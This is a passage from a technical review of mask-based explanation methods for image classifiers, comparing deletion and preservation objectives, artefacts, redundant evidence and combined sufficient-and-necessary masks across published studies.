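The search runs for 300 rounds, which takes about a minute per picture, and uses a smoothness penalty. The probabilities form a 56-by-56 grid, which the method enlarges to cover the picture.

Let $\theta$ stand for the probabilities, $s_c$ for the log-odds of the class and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the sampled masks. The two losses are then

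$$\text{deletion:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, s_c(x_{\text{without}}) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 \right]$$

$$\text{preservation:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ -s_c(x_{\text{only}}) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 \right]$$

The size penalties in the paper's printed formulas seem to be swapped. A mask value of 1 marks a pixel that is kept, but the deletion loss penalizes kept pixels and the preservation loss penalizes removed ones. Taken literally, the deletion penalty would favor removing the whole picture, and the preservation penalty would favor keeping all of it. The goal in the accompanying text is to find the smallest region in both cases, and the versions above follow the text.

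Chang and colleagues made maps with both objectives for a few photographs that a ResNet had classified correctly. They filled the gaps once with the average colour and once with CA-GAN. The deletion maps had more artefacts, especially with the average colour, so they used preservation for the remaining experiments.

This was a visual judgement, without a count. The paper later measures how much of each map falls outside a box around the object in 1,971 images, but it uses that measure to compare types of replacement content, not the two objectives. The measure would also have been an imperfect test, because a mark outside the object can be real evidence from the background.

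### The 999 other classes

Chang and colleagues suspect that deletion is easier to satisfy because the score for one class falls when any of ImageNet's other 999 rises. The log-odds show why. If $o_j$ is the network's raw output for class $j$, then

$$s_c = o_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{o_j}$$

Suppose "dog" has a raw output of 10 and a probability of 0.95. If the edit raises the output for "mop" to 13, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.05, although its own output is still 10. A deletion search can succeed by raising the output for any of the other 999 classes, whereas a preservation search has to keep one particular output above all the others.

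This argument depends on how the loss measures the score. Raising the score for "mop" doesn't help satisfy a deletion loss that uses the raw output for "dog", or Phang and colleagues' entropy loss. Yet the entropy loss also did very poorly when used alone with a fixed classifier, which suggests that deletion has other weaknesses.

Deletion is easier to satisfy with artefacts partly because crude edits lower the score wherever they fall. Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images, which they did not expect to remove the class information. The probability of the correct class was much lower when they filled the gaps with the average colour, blur or noise than with a generative model. A deletion search can therefore lower the score with scattered holes that miss the evidence. The same damage makes preservation harder, because the selected region has to keep the score high in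 spite of it. This would explain why the average colour was worst for the deletion maps, and it would apply even to a classifier with only two classes.

### Breaking a feature without covering it

A related problem is that I-GOS's deletion masks tend to break features without covering them. Qi and colleagues give the example of a daddy longlegs, which has very long, thin legs. One mask covered the legs completely. Another, made without the random noise that I-GOS normally adds during the search, may have lowered the model's confidence merely by cutting through each leg.

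They check for such masks by showing the classifier only the selected pixels. Pixels that contain real evidence should raise the score, while a pattern of cuts should not. The table shows the results on VGG19, a standard convolutional network, when they removed either of two safeguards from the method. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Version of the method | Deletion, 224 × 224 mask | Insertion, 224 × 224 mask | Deletion, 28 × 28 mask | Insertion, 28 × 28 mask |
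|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| Without added noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |

Without the smoothness penalty, the masks scored slightly better on deletion and much worse on insertion, as expected if the search had relied on artefacts. The insertion score fell by 29% for the fine mask but only 9% for the coarse one.

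A low insertion score doesn't prove that a mask is an artefact. If the network needs several pieces of evidence together, a correct deletion mask may also score very low on its own. The cut legs may not be an artefact either, because if cutting them lowers the score, the network depends on them, even if the mask shows only a small part of each. The experiment shows that deletion masks can be incomplete, but it can't distinguish incomplete masks from masks that mark no evidence.

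Qi and colleagues also report that methods like theirs usually work poorly when the original confidence is below 0.01 or the prediction is wrong. Low scores can therefore cause problems for deletion as well as preservation, which weakens Fong and Vedaldi's argument.

### How much of the picture is replaced

The usual argument against preservation is that it replaces most of the picture, which makes the edited picture less like the photographs the classifier was trained on. On four networks, the masks that Trędowicz and colleagues made to preserve a class probability kept an average of 1.0 to 1.7% of the picture and replaced the rest. By contrast, the deletion masks that Major and colleagues made for mammograms replaced an average of 2% of the breast.

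A preservation mask replaces so much of the picture that the fill can influence the result. Wagner and colleagues measured how uncertain several networks' predictions were when the input was only replacement content. With a plain grey picture, AlexNet's prediction was about as uncertain as an even choice among 990 classes, compared with about 60 for GoogLeNet and 160 for ResNet-50. With heavily blurred photographs, the figure for ResNet-50 was about 25. A fill that already favors some classes can help or hinder a preservation mask before the mask has selected anything.

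*Activation-Deactivation* (2025) illustrates the risk with five masked versions of a photograph of an ibex. The classifier labels all five "ibex", but only the version from the paper's own method shows any part of the animal. The other four regions could be artefacts or real evidence from the background, and the label alone isn't enough to tell which. The paper's method restricts the effect of the masked pixels within the network, so there is no need to choose replacement content.

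However, the amount of a picture that a mask replaces is a poor guide to how unusual the result is for the classifier. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* points out that a change too small for people to notice can take an image outside the range of natural images and make the network's output unpredictable. A deletion mask that leaves 98% of a photograph intact can still lower the class score through an artefact in the other 2%.

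### Producing a class that isn't there

Wagner and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that preservation is vulnerable too. They searched 1,000 photographs, each classified correctly by the network with a confidence of at least 0.995, for evidence of the class the network considered least likely. Each search started from an almost completely grey picture and restored pixels to raise the score for that class, with no penalty on the mask's size. Because the mask had a separate value for each pixel and colour channel, it could shade the photograph into new patterns.

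The search produced the absent class in 100% of the photographs, on all four networks tested. In one example, it turned a photograph of a lizard into a pattern that the network classified as "limousine" with a probability of 1. The search also worked on a plain black picture, which contains no evidence for any object. Shading it between black and grey was enough to produce each of the 998 classes tested.

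The gradient filter in FGVis prevents this by blocking the part of the gradient that passes through any internal unit whose activation on the edited picture falls outside the range between zero and its value on the original. With this filter, the rate fell to 0.2% on VGG16 and to zero on the other three networks. For the black picture, it was between 0 and 0.1%.

The result weakens the argument that deletion is easier because any of the 999 other classes will do. Raising the least likely class should be one of the hardest tasks for the search, yet the search always succeeded without the filter. Deletion may have more ways to succeed, but that makes little difference if the mask is flexible enough to produce any class.

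Most preservation masks are much less flexible. They explain a class that the network already detects, carry a penalty or limit on size, and often use a coarse grid. A 28-by-28 mask has 784 values, compared with about 150,000 for a mask with three colour channels at 224 by 224. Wagner and colleagues ran the test only with searches that build up a picture from nothing, which they considered especially vulnerable, and did not test deletion. The 100% rate therefore shows what an unconstrained preservation search can do and doesn't measure how often ordinary masks are artefacts.

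The same problem may also occur under more normal conditions. When Wagner and colleagues searched for evidence of the lizard itself, the mask was much sparser without the filter, and they suspect that the search had introduced some structures. Lim and colleagues' masks may be another example, since they showed "evidence" for all ten CIFAR-10 classes in pictures of just one.

### What the difference depends on

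The choice of replacement content probably has the largest effect on which objective is easier to satisfy with artefacts. Crude fills lower the score wherever they are placed, which makes the deletion objective easier to satisfy and the preservation objective harder. A good generative model does less damage. If a mask cuts through an animal's leg, the model may redraw the missing piece from the visible ends, so that the cut no longer lowers the score. But a generative model could also make preservation too easy by redrawing much of an animal from a small fragment.

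Fine masks cause problems for both objectives. In Chang and colleagues' preservation maps, coarser grids removed artefacts, and maps made with the average colour needed a coarser grid than those made with CA-GAN. Even with CA-GAN, small marks remained outside the objects. For deletion, Major and colleagues filled holes with realistic healthy tissue, but their masks still became scattered when they dropped the size and smoothness penalties. The average distance from the marked masses rose from 137 to 163 pixels.

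The starting mask should matter most when the search has few other constraints. A search that starts from a blank picture has to create everything in the classifier's input, whereas the whole photograph already contains the real evidence. Wagner and colleagues found that both starting points gave similar masks for each objective when they used their filter, but the filter would have blocked many of the artefacts that a blank start allows.

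These comparisons come from older convolutional networks, and the difference could be smaller on newer ones. Kelly and colleagues found in 2025 that large modern networks can recognize objects in almost entirely blank pictures. If such networks also tolerate scattered holes better, a deletion search would gain less from random damage.

Trędowicz and colleagues tested preservation masks on newer networks. Their search uses random crops and other variations, partly to discourage masks that exploit the blur. When they randomized all the network's weights, the new masks overlapped with the originals by only 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match, so the masks don't simply trace edges in the photograph. But the test can't rule out artefacts, because an artefact that exploits a particular network would also change with its weights.

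Another of their tests is more informative because it uses replacement content that was not used in the search. They kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and estimated the rest from neighbouring pixels, with some noise. On two vision transformers, the explained class kept an average probability of 74% and 76% with their masks, compared with 24% and 26% for extremal perturbations. Both methods look for regions that support the class, so the objective doesn't determine whether a mask will work with a different fill. The comparison includes no masks optimized for deletion alone, so it can't show which objective is more prone to artefacts.

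A fair test would use the same network, photographs, class score, replacement content, grid, smoothness penalty, starting mask and selected area for both objectives. It would then test each finished mask with a new kind of fill, alongside a random mask of equal area and smoothness to measure the damage from the edit alone. Masks that select real evidence should keep most of their effect under the new fill, while many that rely on artefacts should lose it.

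Researchers could also add a border of unrelated texture to each photograph and let the mask edit only the border. For deletion, they would measure how often the search can destroy the classification while the photograph stays visible. For preservation, they would blank out the photograph and measure how often the search can restore the original score from the border alone. Every success would be an artefact because the border is known to be irrelevant, so the two rates would be directly comparable.

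## How much redundant evidence real networks use

Even when neither mask relies on artefacts, published results differ on which objective gives the larger region. In Dabkowski and Gal's photograph of seals, the SSR is tiny and shows part of one face, while the SDR is much larger. Wagner and colleagues instead report that deletion masks generally contain fewer pixels than preservation masks.

Neither observation is a systematic measurement. The seal example is a single photograph, and Wagner and colleagues compared their masks by eye on GoogLeNet. The two papers also describe different kinds of size, since a mask can cover more objects than another and still contain fewer pixels. In the hockey pictures, Wagner and colleagues' deletion masks extended from the puck to the players and their sticks, but removed only some of the pixels from each.

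### Close rivals and stopping rules

Under the k-of-n rule, the SDR is larger when fewer than half of the pieces are enough for the label, and the SSR is larger when the label needs well over half. Wagner and colleagues think the most likely reason their deletion masks are smaller is that changing a small part of a picture can turn one breed of dog into another, whereas producing a particular label takes a certain amount of evidence. They did not test this explanation.

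An invented example shows how a close rival could have this effect. Suppose a photograph contains ten pieces of evidence for "Irish terrier", and each visible piece adds 1 to that class's raw output. Eight of the pieces are also evidence for "Airedale terrier", whose raw output is 0.5 plus 1 for each of those eight that is visible. A third class, which the grey replacement content slightly resembles, always has a raw output of 5.5. When the whole photograph is visible, the probability of "Irish terrier" is 0.81.

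| Test | Pieces, without the Airedale class | Pieces, with the Airedale class |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest region that keeps the label | 6 | 6 |
| Smallest region whose removal changes the label | 5 | **2** |
| Smallest region whose removal pushes the score below 0.1 | 7 | 7 |

Without the Airedale class, this is the k-of-n rule with k = 6. Adding the Airedale class shrinks the deletion region from five pieces to two, because removing the two features that distinguish the breeds is enough to change the label. The probability of "Irish terrier" is still 0.37 after those two are removed, and lowering it below 0.1 requires removing seven pieces, with or without the Airedale class.

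The stopping rule therefore matters, and the two papers used different ones. Wagner and colleagues tried up to 13 weights for the size penalty, stopping when another class ranked first for deletion, or when the original class ranked first for preservation. Dabkowski and Gal made the seal masks with Fong and Vedaldi's optimization, which keeps lowering the score as long as the gain outweighs the penalty. This difference probably explains part of the conflict, but neither paper tried both rules on the same pictures.

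Kelly and Chockler provide some evidence that close rivals matter in real networks. When they removed the pixels that a ResNet-50 needed for the label "colobus monkey", the network switched to "guenon", another monkey. In another image, the label changed from "ladybug" to "leaf beetle". They found that the old and new labels were usually not far apart in ImageNet's class hierarchy. Exceptions included a picture whose label changed from "ox" to "moped".

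Mask resolution may also contribute. Most pixels in Wagner and colleagues' fine masks lie along edges. A fine deletion mask can break an edge by removing a few pixels, as in the daddy longlegs example, while a preservation mask has to keep enough of the edge for the network to recognize it. The smooth patches used for the seals can't make such thin cuts. This is also an inference, since no experiment here varied resolution while comparing the sizes of the two regions.

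Wagner and colleagues used the probability in the deletion loss and its logarithm in the preservation loss, so the same penalty weight doesn't restrict both masks equally. Both kinds of mask were denser on ResNet-50 and VGG16 than on the other two networks, and Wagner and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and VGG16 may be more robust. Redundancy alone would not explain why both kinds were denser, because it should make preservation masks smaller.

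### Counting sufficient regions

Shitole and colleagues measured how common redundancy is by counting the sufficient regions in ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, using a VGG network and their 49-patch grid. A region counted if the network kept at least 90% of its original confidence with the rest of the picture set to zero, and if no smaller part of the region met that threshold.

The paper reports an average of about two regions per picture when regions may not share any patches, and about five when two regions may share one patch. However, its breakdown contradicts the first average. With the widest search, it lists 79% of pictures with one region, 15% with two and 3% with three or four, which gives an average of about 1.2 rather than the stated 1.87.

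A later study supports the lower figure. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) ran the same search on VGG19 for 3,923 ImageNet pictures. The search found only one region in 83% of them, and the published counts average 1.25 per picture. These are minimum counts, because a search can miss regions. Shitole and colleagues found more whenever they widened their search.

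### Structured attention graphs

Shitole and colleagues display the regions in a structured attention graph. The top row shows three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. The rows below show each region with one patch removed, then two, and so on, along with the classifier's confidence in each version. A branch ends when the confidence falls below 40%. On a small scale, the graph therefore shows both which regions are enough for the classification and, where removing a patch sharply lowers the confidence, which patch a region depends on.

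In their user study, people predicted the network's scores much better with the graph than with ordinary heatmaps. The study also included 40 students who used reduced versions of the graph. Their predictions were significantly worse when they saw only the sufficient regions, and not how much the network's confidence dropped when parts of those regions were missing.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the study concerned pictures with several explanations. The benefit could be smaller for pictures with only one explanation, which seem to be the majority at a 90% threshold.

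### Keeping the label or keeping the confidence

The number of regions depends heavily on what they have to preserve. Chockler and colleagues showed this with their own method, MULTEX, which works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each pixel contributes to the label, by covering many combinations of areas.
2. Place a circular window at a random position and show the network only what is inside it.
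3. If the label doesn't return, enlarge the window, and if that fails, move it towards pixels with higher estimates.
4. Once the label returns, discard the pixels in the window that the network doesn't need.
5. Repeat from other starting positions and keep the largest set of regions that don't overlap.

They ran it twice on each network, first requiring a region to keep the label and 90% of the original confidence, then requiring only the label. The averages and percentages below are calculated from their counts for ImageNet images.

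| Network | Average regions, 90% of confidence | Pictures with one region | Average regions, label only | Pictures with one region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.7 | 52% | 3.4 | 8% |
| ConvNeXt (large) | 1.2 | 87% | 4.3 | 2% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 1.1 | 95% | 1.5 | 69% |

ConvNeXt's results differ the most between the label test and the confidence test. It looks highly redundant on the first, because several separate parts of a picture are each enough for its label, but not on the second, because it usually needs much more of the picture to be as confident as before. The vision transformer has few separate regions that are sufficient on either test, although a search based on compact windows could miss regions whose pixels are scattered.

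The extra regions can reveal errors that a single mask would miss. In a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "racket", MULTEX found two regions that included part of a tennis racket and a third on the player's shorts. The shorts alone gave a confidence of 0.25, slightly more than either of the racket regions did.

Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, also required only that the label stay the same. Their search removes the least important segments until any further removal would change the label. The paper calls what remains a "view". The search then removes that view from the original picture and repeats the process on the rest, until the rest no longer gets the label. In a photograph of a cat, it found six views for a ResNet-101, including an eye with facial stripes, an ear and the stripes on the body.

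Accuracy rose with the number of views. The network correctly classified 54% of the pictures with one view, 81% of those with two and 94% of those with ten or more. Networks that used more views on average were also more accurate. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues found that sufficient regions were larger on average for misclassified pictures in all 15 of their networks. For one ConvNeXt, these regions averaged 12.2% of the image area for misclassified pictures and 7.5% for correctly classified ones.

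These results suggest that the SSR is smallest in pictures where the network has the most alternatives to it. The gap between the SSR and the SDR should then be widest in easy pictures such as the seals, where deletion must remove many alternatives. In difficult pictures, the SSR should be larger and deletion should have less to remove. Neither study tested this prediction.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

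Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, applied Shitole and colleagues' search to 13 networks and 5,000 ImageNet images. They describe two ways a network can tolerate missing evidence. A "disjunctive" network needs only a few patches, which can be any of several combinations. In a "compositional" network, confidence builds up from many patches, so losing one lowers it only a little.

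To tell them apart, they counted sufficient regions and then removed patches from each region one at a time. The table's last column counts the reduced regions that kept at least half of the original confidence. A high count indicates compositional behaviour. "Distilled" means that the transformer was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network.

| Network | Sufficient regions | Patches per region | Reduced regions with half the confidence |
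|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (older convolutional) | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 (older training) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50 (newer training, version C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| Nest-T (transformer) | 7.2 | 8.8 | 6,006 |
| PiT-S (transformer) | 7.9 | 7.5 | 3,862 |
| PiT-S, distilled | 10.1 | 5.9 | 334 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled transformer) | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

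Jiang and colleagues conclude that transformers trained without distillation are more compositional, while convolutional networks and distilled transformers are more disjunctive. ConvNeXt has features of both, with many small regions whose confidence declines slowly.

The division is less clear in the first two columns. The two older convolutional networks have fewer sufficient regions than any of the transformers, and their regions are about as large as PiT-S's. How a network was trained can matter as much as whether it is a transformer. Newer training methods raised ResNet-50's count from 6.8 to 11.0 without changing its architecture.

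The averages in the last column are also hard to interpret. A region of eight patches has only 254 smaller parts, so nine such regions have about 2,300 in total, far fewer than Swin-T's average of 7,268. Either a minority of pictures with very large regions raises the average, or the count includes the same part more than once.

Jiang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training versions of ConvNeXt that differed only in normalization, the step that rescales a network's internal values. Replacing layer normalization, common in transformers, with batch normalization, common in convolutional networks, left the number and size of the sufficient regions almost unchanged but reduced the count of reduced regions from 3,090 to 673. In a similar test on Swin-T, that count fell from 4,276 to 943. The researchers suggest that batch normalization lets a few strong internal signals dominate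 the prediction, so losing one patch matters more.

Another experiment tested whether the evidence one network uses also works for others. Saliency maps made for older convolutional networks selected pixels that all the other network types recognized well, but maps made for ConvNeXt worked much less well on the older networks. The newer networks therefore seem to use most of the older ones' evidence and some of their own, so a deletion search would have more to remove.

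### What the counts imply for the two regions

An image can have many sufficient regions and still have a small SDR, because removing one or two pieces that the regions share can make them all insufficient. Jiang and colleagues' counts have this limitation because their regions overlap. Without overlap, LeViT-256's 12.6 regions of 5.5 patches would cover 69 patches, but the grid has only 49.

Counts of sufficient regions that don't overlap are more informative. If a picture has only one, what remains after removing the SSR is not sufficient. The SSR is then also a destroying region, so the SDR can't be larger than the SSR. At a 90% threshold, this would apply to about 80% of pictures on VGG networks, which is the pattern that Wagner and colleagues describe. But this assumes that the search missed no sufficient regions, and "destroying" here means only that the confidence falls below 90% of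 its original value.

To push the class score below a tenth of its original value, a deletion search must break every region that keeps at least a tenth, including the weaker ones. When Chockler and colleagues lowered the threshold of Shitole and colleagues' search to 0.1 on VGG19, the average number of regions per picture rose from 1.25 to 2.4, and the share of pictures with only one fell from 83% to 39%. They object that most of these regions don't restore the original label. That is a good reason not to present the regions as explanations of the label, but it doesn't matter for a deletion objective that measures the class score.

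With two or more separate regions, the counts no longer show which objective gives the larger mask. For two regions of eight patches, deletion might need to remove only two patches if each region depends on one particular patch, or nearly all sixteen if each is still sufficient after losing most of its patches. In Kawano and colleagues' method, removing all the views changes the label by construction, so the smallest region whose removal changes the label can't be larger than all the views combined.

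This could also explain how Wagner and colleagues' deletion masks can be small even if the network uses redundant evidence. A pixel-level mask might disrupt each of several views by deleting a few thin strips from it, and the strips together could still cover less area than one complete view.

### Measuring the gap

Measuring redundancy directly would require finding the SSR and the SDR of the same pictures, with the same network, replacement content and threshold. Kelly and Chockler come close to this. Their sufficient regions cover 4% of the picture on average, and regions that are also necessary and match the original confidence cover 53%. They give no average for regions that only have to be necessary.

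The 53% is therefore an upper limit for the SDR when the test is a change of label. The true figure could be even under 4%, because many of the pixels may be there only to preserve the label or adjust the confidence. In the washbasin picture, for example, a smaller region passed both label tests with a confidence of 0.76. The search then added pixels to bring the confidence down to the original 0.6, and the final region contained 82% of the pixels.

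The 4% figure also depends on the order in which the search adds pixels. When Kelly and Chockler took the order from LIME, another explanation method, the average sufficient region grew to about 14% of the picture, while the larger regions stayed at about 54%. An inefficient search can therefore make the SSR look more than three times as large, enough to change which of the two regions appears bigger.

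Kawano and colleagues' method could be extended to measure the gap. It already finds sufficient regions and a combined region whose removal changes the label. Shrinking the combined region until the label returned would give an estimate of the SDR, which could be compared with the smallest of the sufficient regions in the same picture.

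## Whether a combined mask reconciles the two or hides the difference

A combined mask reconciles the SSR and the SDR by requiring one region to pass both the preservation and deletion tests. This settles which region to show, but not whether the evidence in it was redundant or jointly required, which a reader may also want to know. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, by Bharti, Yi and Sulam, gives the fullest theory of when a single region can serve both purposes.

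### A loss with an adjustable weight

Write $f(S)$ for the model's average prediction when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others take random ones. $f(N)$ is the prediction for the whole input, and $f(\emptyset)$ is the average when every feature is random. The random values serve as the replacement content. Bharti and colleagues define two errors for a region, here with the absolute difference as the measure of distance:

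$$\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) = |f(N) - f(S)| \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{nec}}(S) = |f(N \setminus S) - f(\emptyset)|$$

A region is sufficient if the first error is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$, and necessary if the second is. The combined loss is a weighted average of the two, which the search minimizes under a cap on the region's size:

$$\Delta_{\text{uni}}(S) = \alpha\, \Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) + (1-\alpha)\, \Delta_{\text{nec}}(S)$$

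Setting $\alpha$ to 1 leaves a preservation objective and setting it to 0 leaves a deletion objective. In between, the combined error limits the error on each test, but only loosely for a test with little weight. Neither error can be negative, so if the combined error is $\epsilon$, the sufficiency error is at most $\epsilon/\alpha$ and the necessity error at most $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$. With a combined error of 0.05 and equal weights, each error is at most 0.10. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the sufficiency error is at most 0.06, but the necessity error could be as high as 0.50.

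### When one region can pass both tests

A sufficient region and a necessary region need not overlap. They must overlap, however, if the tolerance is less than half the distance between $f(N)$ and $f(\emptyset)$ and either the sufficient region is super sufficient or the necessary region is super necessary. A region is super sufficient if every region containing it is also sufficient, and super necessary if every region containing it is also necessary.

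If the sufficient region is super sufficient and the necessary region is super necessary, their union is both sufficient and necessary. The union is at least as large as the larger region and, because the two overlap, smaller than the sum of their sizes. If one region contains the other, the union is the larger region.

The union can still be much larger than necessary. Suppose a classifier needs any six of ten equal pieces. A preservation search might return pieces 1 to 6 and a deletion search pieces 6 to 10. Their union is all ten pieces, although pieces 1 to 6 alone pass both tests.

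The "super" properties are also hard to establish. On a grid of 49 patches, a five-patch region is contained in 2^44 regions, or about 18 trillion. A sufficient region can lack the property, as when Kelly and Chockler restored a few pixels to a ladybug image and the classification changed to newt. Because the sufficiency error is a distance, a region can also fail by scoring too high. The washbasin region that scored 0.76, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture, would fail at a tolerance of 0.1.

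Some current methods assume that adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. *MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, relies on this assumption to confirm that a set is minimal by removing one feature at a time, without trying every smaller combination. If the assumption fails, some region still passes both tests, because the whole picture always does, but the limit on the region's size no longer holds.

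### Brain scans and smiling faces

Bharti and colleagues tested the theory on CT scans of the head, using a ResNet-18 trained to detect haemorrhages. They examined 20 scans that the network had classified as positive, from a dataset of 752,803 labelled scans. For each one they optimized masks with $\alpha$ at 0, 0.5 and 1, keeping the penalties on size and roughness the same. They used the average training image as the replacement content.

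The preservation masks covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them. The deletion masks covered at least part of every haemorrhage. The combined masks looked nearly identical to the deletion masks, as the theory predicts when the sufficient region lies inside the necessary one. Bharti and colleagues say the sufficient regions were super sufficient but report no test of this claim.

They also compared these masks with four widely used saliency methods, turning each method's map into regions at a range of cut-offs. None of the four found necessary regions. The combined masks passed both tests but were larger than the preservation masks.

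"Necessary" has a weak meaning here, though. In one scan, hiding the deletion region brought the prediction down to about 0.64, which is also the network's prediction for the average training image. The definition asks only for a return to that baseline. If the network counts anything above 0.5 as a haemorrhage, the scan would still be positive after losing its "necessary" evidence. (The appendix also prints the sufficiency error twice in the combined loss. This must be a misprint, since $\alpha$ would otherwise have no effect.)

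The second experiment used a collection of 30,000 celebrity faces and a network that detects smiles with about 94% accuracy. Bharti and colleagues trained one network to draw preservation masks and another to draw deletion masks, then compared them on 100 smiling faces. The preservation masks covered only the smile, while the deletion masks also covered other features, mainly the dimples and eyes. The deletion masks were better even at preserving the prediction.

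That last result is less odd given that the preservation masks were smaller. Their size penalty was ten times as large (1 versus 0.1), so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the objective.

Bharti and colleagues then used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill in the hidden parts of some faces. When they hid only the preservation region, the model kept producing smiles, presumably because the dimples and eyes still suggested a smile. When they hid the deletion region, half of the generated faces had no smile. This check is useful because the masks were made with a different kind of fill. However, the researchers did not train a combined mask. They treated the deletion masks as solutions to the combined problem because those masks passed both tests.

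In both experiments, then, the combined region was essentially the deletion region. With jointly required evidence, it would instead have been the preservation region.

### What the combined mask can't distinguish

The two-cue examples make the difficulty plain. With equal weights and a size penalty of 0.1 per cue, the sum of the two tests gives these losses:

| Selected region | Combined loss, redundant cues | Combined loss, jointly required cues |
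|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Both | **−0.75** | **−0.75** |

The search selects both cues in either case, with the same loss. The rejected regions also have similar losses in the two cases, so recording the whole search would not help much. Only the interaction term shows whether A makes B more or less useful, and the combined loss cancels that term. The same cancellation made the search easy.

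The problem extends beyond two cues. For any classifier score $f$, define a mirror image

$$f^*(S) = f(N) + f(\emptyset) - f(N \setminus S)$$

If the score under $f$ stays high when a region is removed, that region alone gets a low score under $f^*$, and the reverse. Evidence that is redundant under $f$ is therefore jointly required under $f^*$. But $f^*(N \setminus S) - f^*(S)$ equals $f(N \setminus S) - f(S)$ for every region $S$, so an equal-weight loss on the raw scores is the same for both functions, and even an exhaustive search cannot distinguish $f$ from $f^*$ using this loss. Taking logarithms or using unequal weights changes the loss values, but the best mask can still be the same.

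A combined mask can hide how well a classifier copes with a partly hidden object. Under the k-of-n rule, a classifier keeps its label as long as at least k of n pieces are visible, so a region that passes both the preservation and deletion tests needs the larger of k and n − k + 1 pieces. With ten pieces, that is nine whether k is 2 or 9. The classifier with k = 2 keeps its label with eight pieces covered, while the one with k = 9 loses it when any two are covered, but both get the same mask.

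Scoring the parts of a combined mask separately can show whether the cues are redundant or jointly required. Reporting the two test scores beside the mask isn't enough, because they are the same in both two-cue examples: 0.97 for the combined region alone and 0.02 for the rest of the picture. If the mask has two distinct patches, running each one alone gives 0.92 and 0.90 in the redundant case, but 0.05 and 0.08 in the jointly required case. This takes only two more runs of the classifier, but it is less practical when the mask is one connected patch or contains many pieces.

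The link that Bharti and colleagues prove between the combined error and Shapley values has the same limitation. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what a player adds over every order in which the players could join. If the selected region and the rest of the picture are the two players, a low combined error guarantees a high Shapley value for the region. The paper states this for any $\alpha$, but the proof works only for equal weights, and the redundant cues are a counterexample at $\alpha = 1$. There, A adds 0.90 if it joins first and 0.07 if it joins last, so its value is 0.485, well below the 0.90 that the stated bound would guarantee. In the jointly required case, B adds 0.06 if it joins first and 0.92 if it joins last, so its value is 0.49, almost the same as A's even though the order has the opposite effect.

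### A user who wants all the evidence

A defender of combined masks can reply that many users don't need this distinction. A radiologist checking whether a network noticed every haemorrhage would find a mask over all of them more useful than one over the largest. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* similarly notes that regions that are both sufficient and necessary are generally larger than sufficient ones and contain more information. Its search also found no image with more than one sufficient region among its brain scans and skin lesion images. If that is right, those images contain little redundancy for a combined mask to hide.

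I think this reply is right about the choice between a combined mask and a preservation mask, 

but a combined mask can still leave evidence out. Suppose again that a classifier recognizes each of two dogs from its muzzle and ears together. The smallest region that passes both tests contains the muzzle and ears of one dog and only the muzzle or the ears of the other. The mask makes the dogs look unequal, although the network treats them alike. Collecting every piece that belongs to some minimal sufficient region would give both dogs in full.

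The distinction can also matter to the radiologist. If a mask covers two haemorrhages, the network may be able to detect either one alone, or it may need both. In the second case it could miss a patient who has only one.

### Ways to report both answers

For the two cues, the main ways of reporting the evidence give these results:

| What the reader gets | Redundant cues | Jointly required cues |
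|---|---|---|
| One combined mask | A and B | A and B |
| Separate masks | Preservation: A. Deletion: A and B | Preservation: A and B. Deletion: B |
| A sweep over α, with the size penalty | A and B up to 0.94, then A | B up to 0.08, then A and B |
| A list of minimal sufficient regions | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |

The simplest remedy is to compute separate masks for deletion and preservation. This requires two searches, and the mask sizes can be meaningfully compared only if both searches use the same threshold and replacement content. Each mask still shows only one of several regions that may be equally good.

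One picture can also show both answers. Kelly and Chockler mark the sufficient pixels inside the larger region that passes both tests. With redundant cues, the inner region would cover A but not B, while with jointly required cues it would fill the whole mask. Their search finds all its regions from a single ranking of the pixels, in about six seconds per picture on a ResNet-50. *SUNY* (2024) uses a heatmap with separate colour scales for necessity and sufficiency. Redundant cues should each appear sufficient but not necessary, and jointly required cues necessary but not sufficient.

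In the table, the two cases give the same mask at every $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, so a sweep in steps of 0.1 would reveal the difference only at 0 and 1, where each mask is optimized for a single objective. Intermediate settings are more useful when the mask's area is too limited to include every kind of evidence. In the earlier picture of two dogs and a lead, a mask limited to one object switches from the lead to a dog when $\alpha$ passes 0.5.

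Bharti and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on two prediction tasks with ten features each, using 100 test cases per task and capping the selection at three, six or nine features. With a cap of three, the selection moved steadily further from the deletion result as $\alpha$ rose. With a cap of nine, the selection for one task barely changed until $\alpha$ passed 0.8.

That task used a linear model, for which the two objectives should agree and $\alpha$ should not matter. The replacement content probably explains the discrepancy. The features were correlated, and the random values had to fit the features left in place, so a visible feature could partly stand in for a hidden one. A generative fill could create redundancy in a photograph in the same way, even if the classifier has none.

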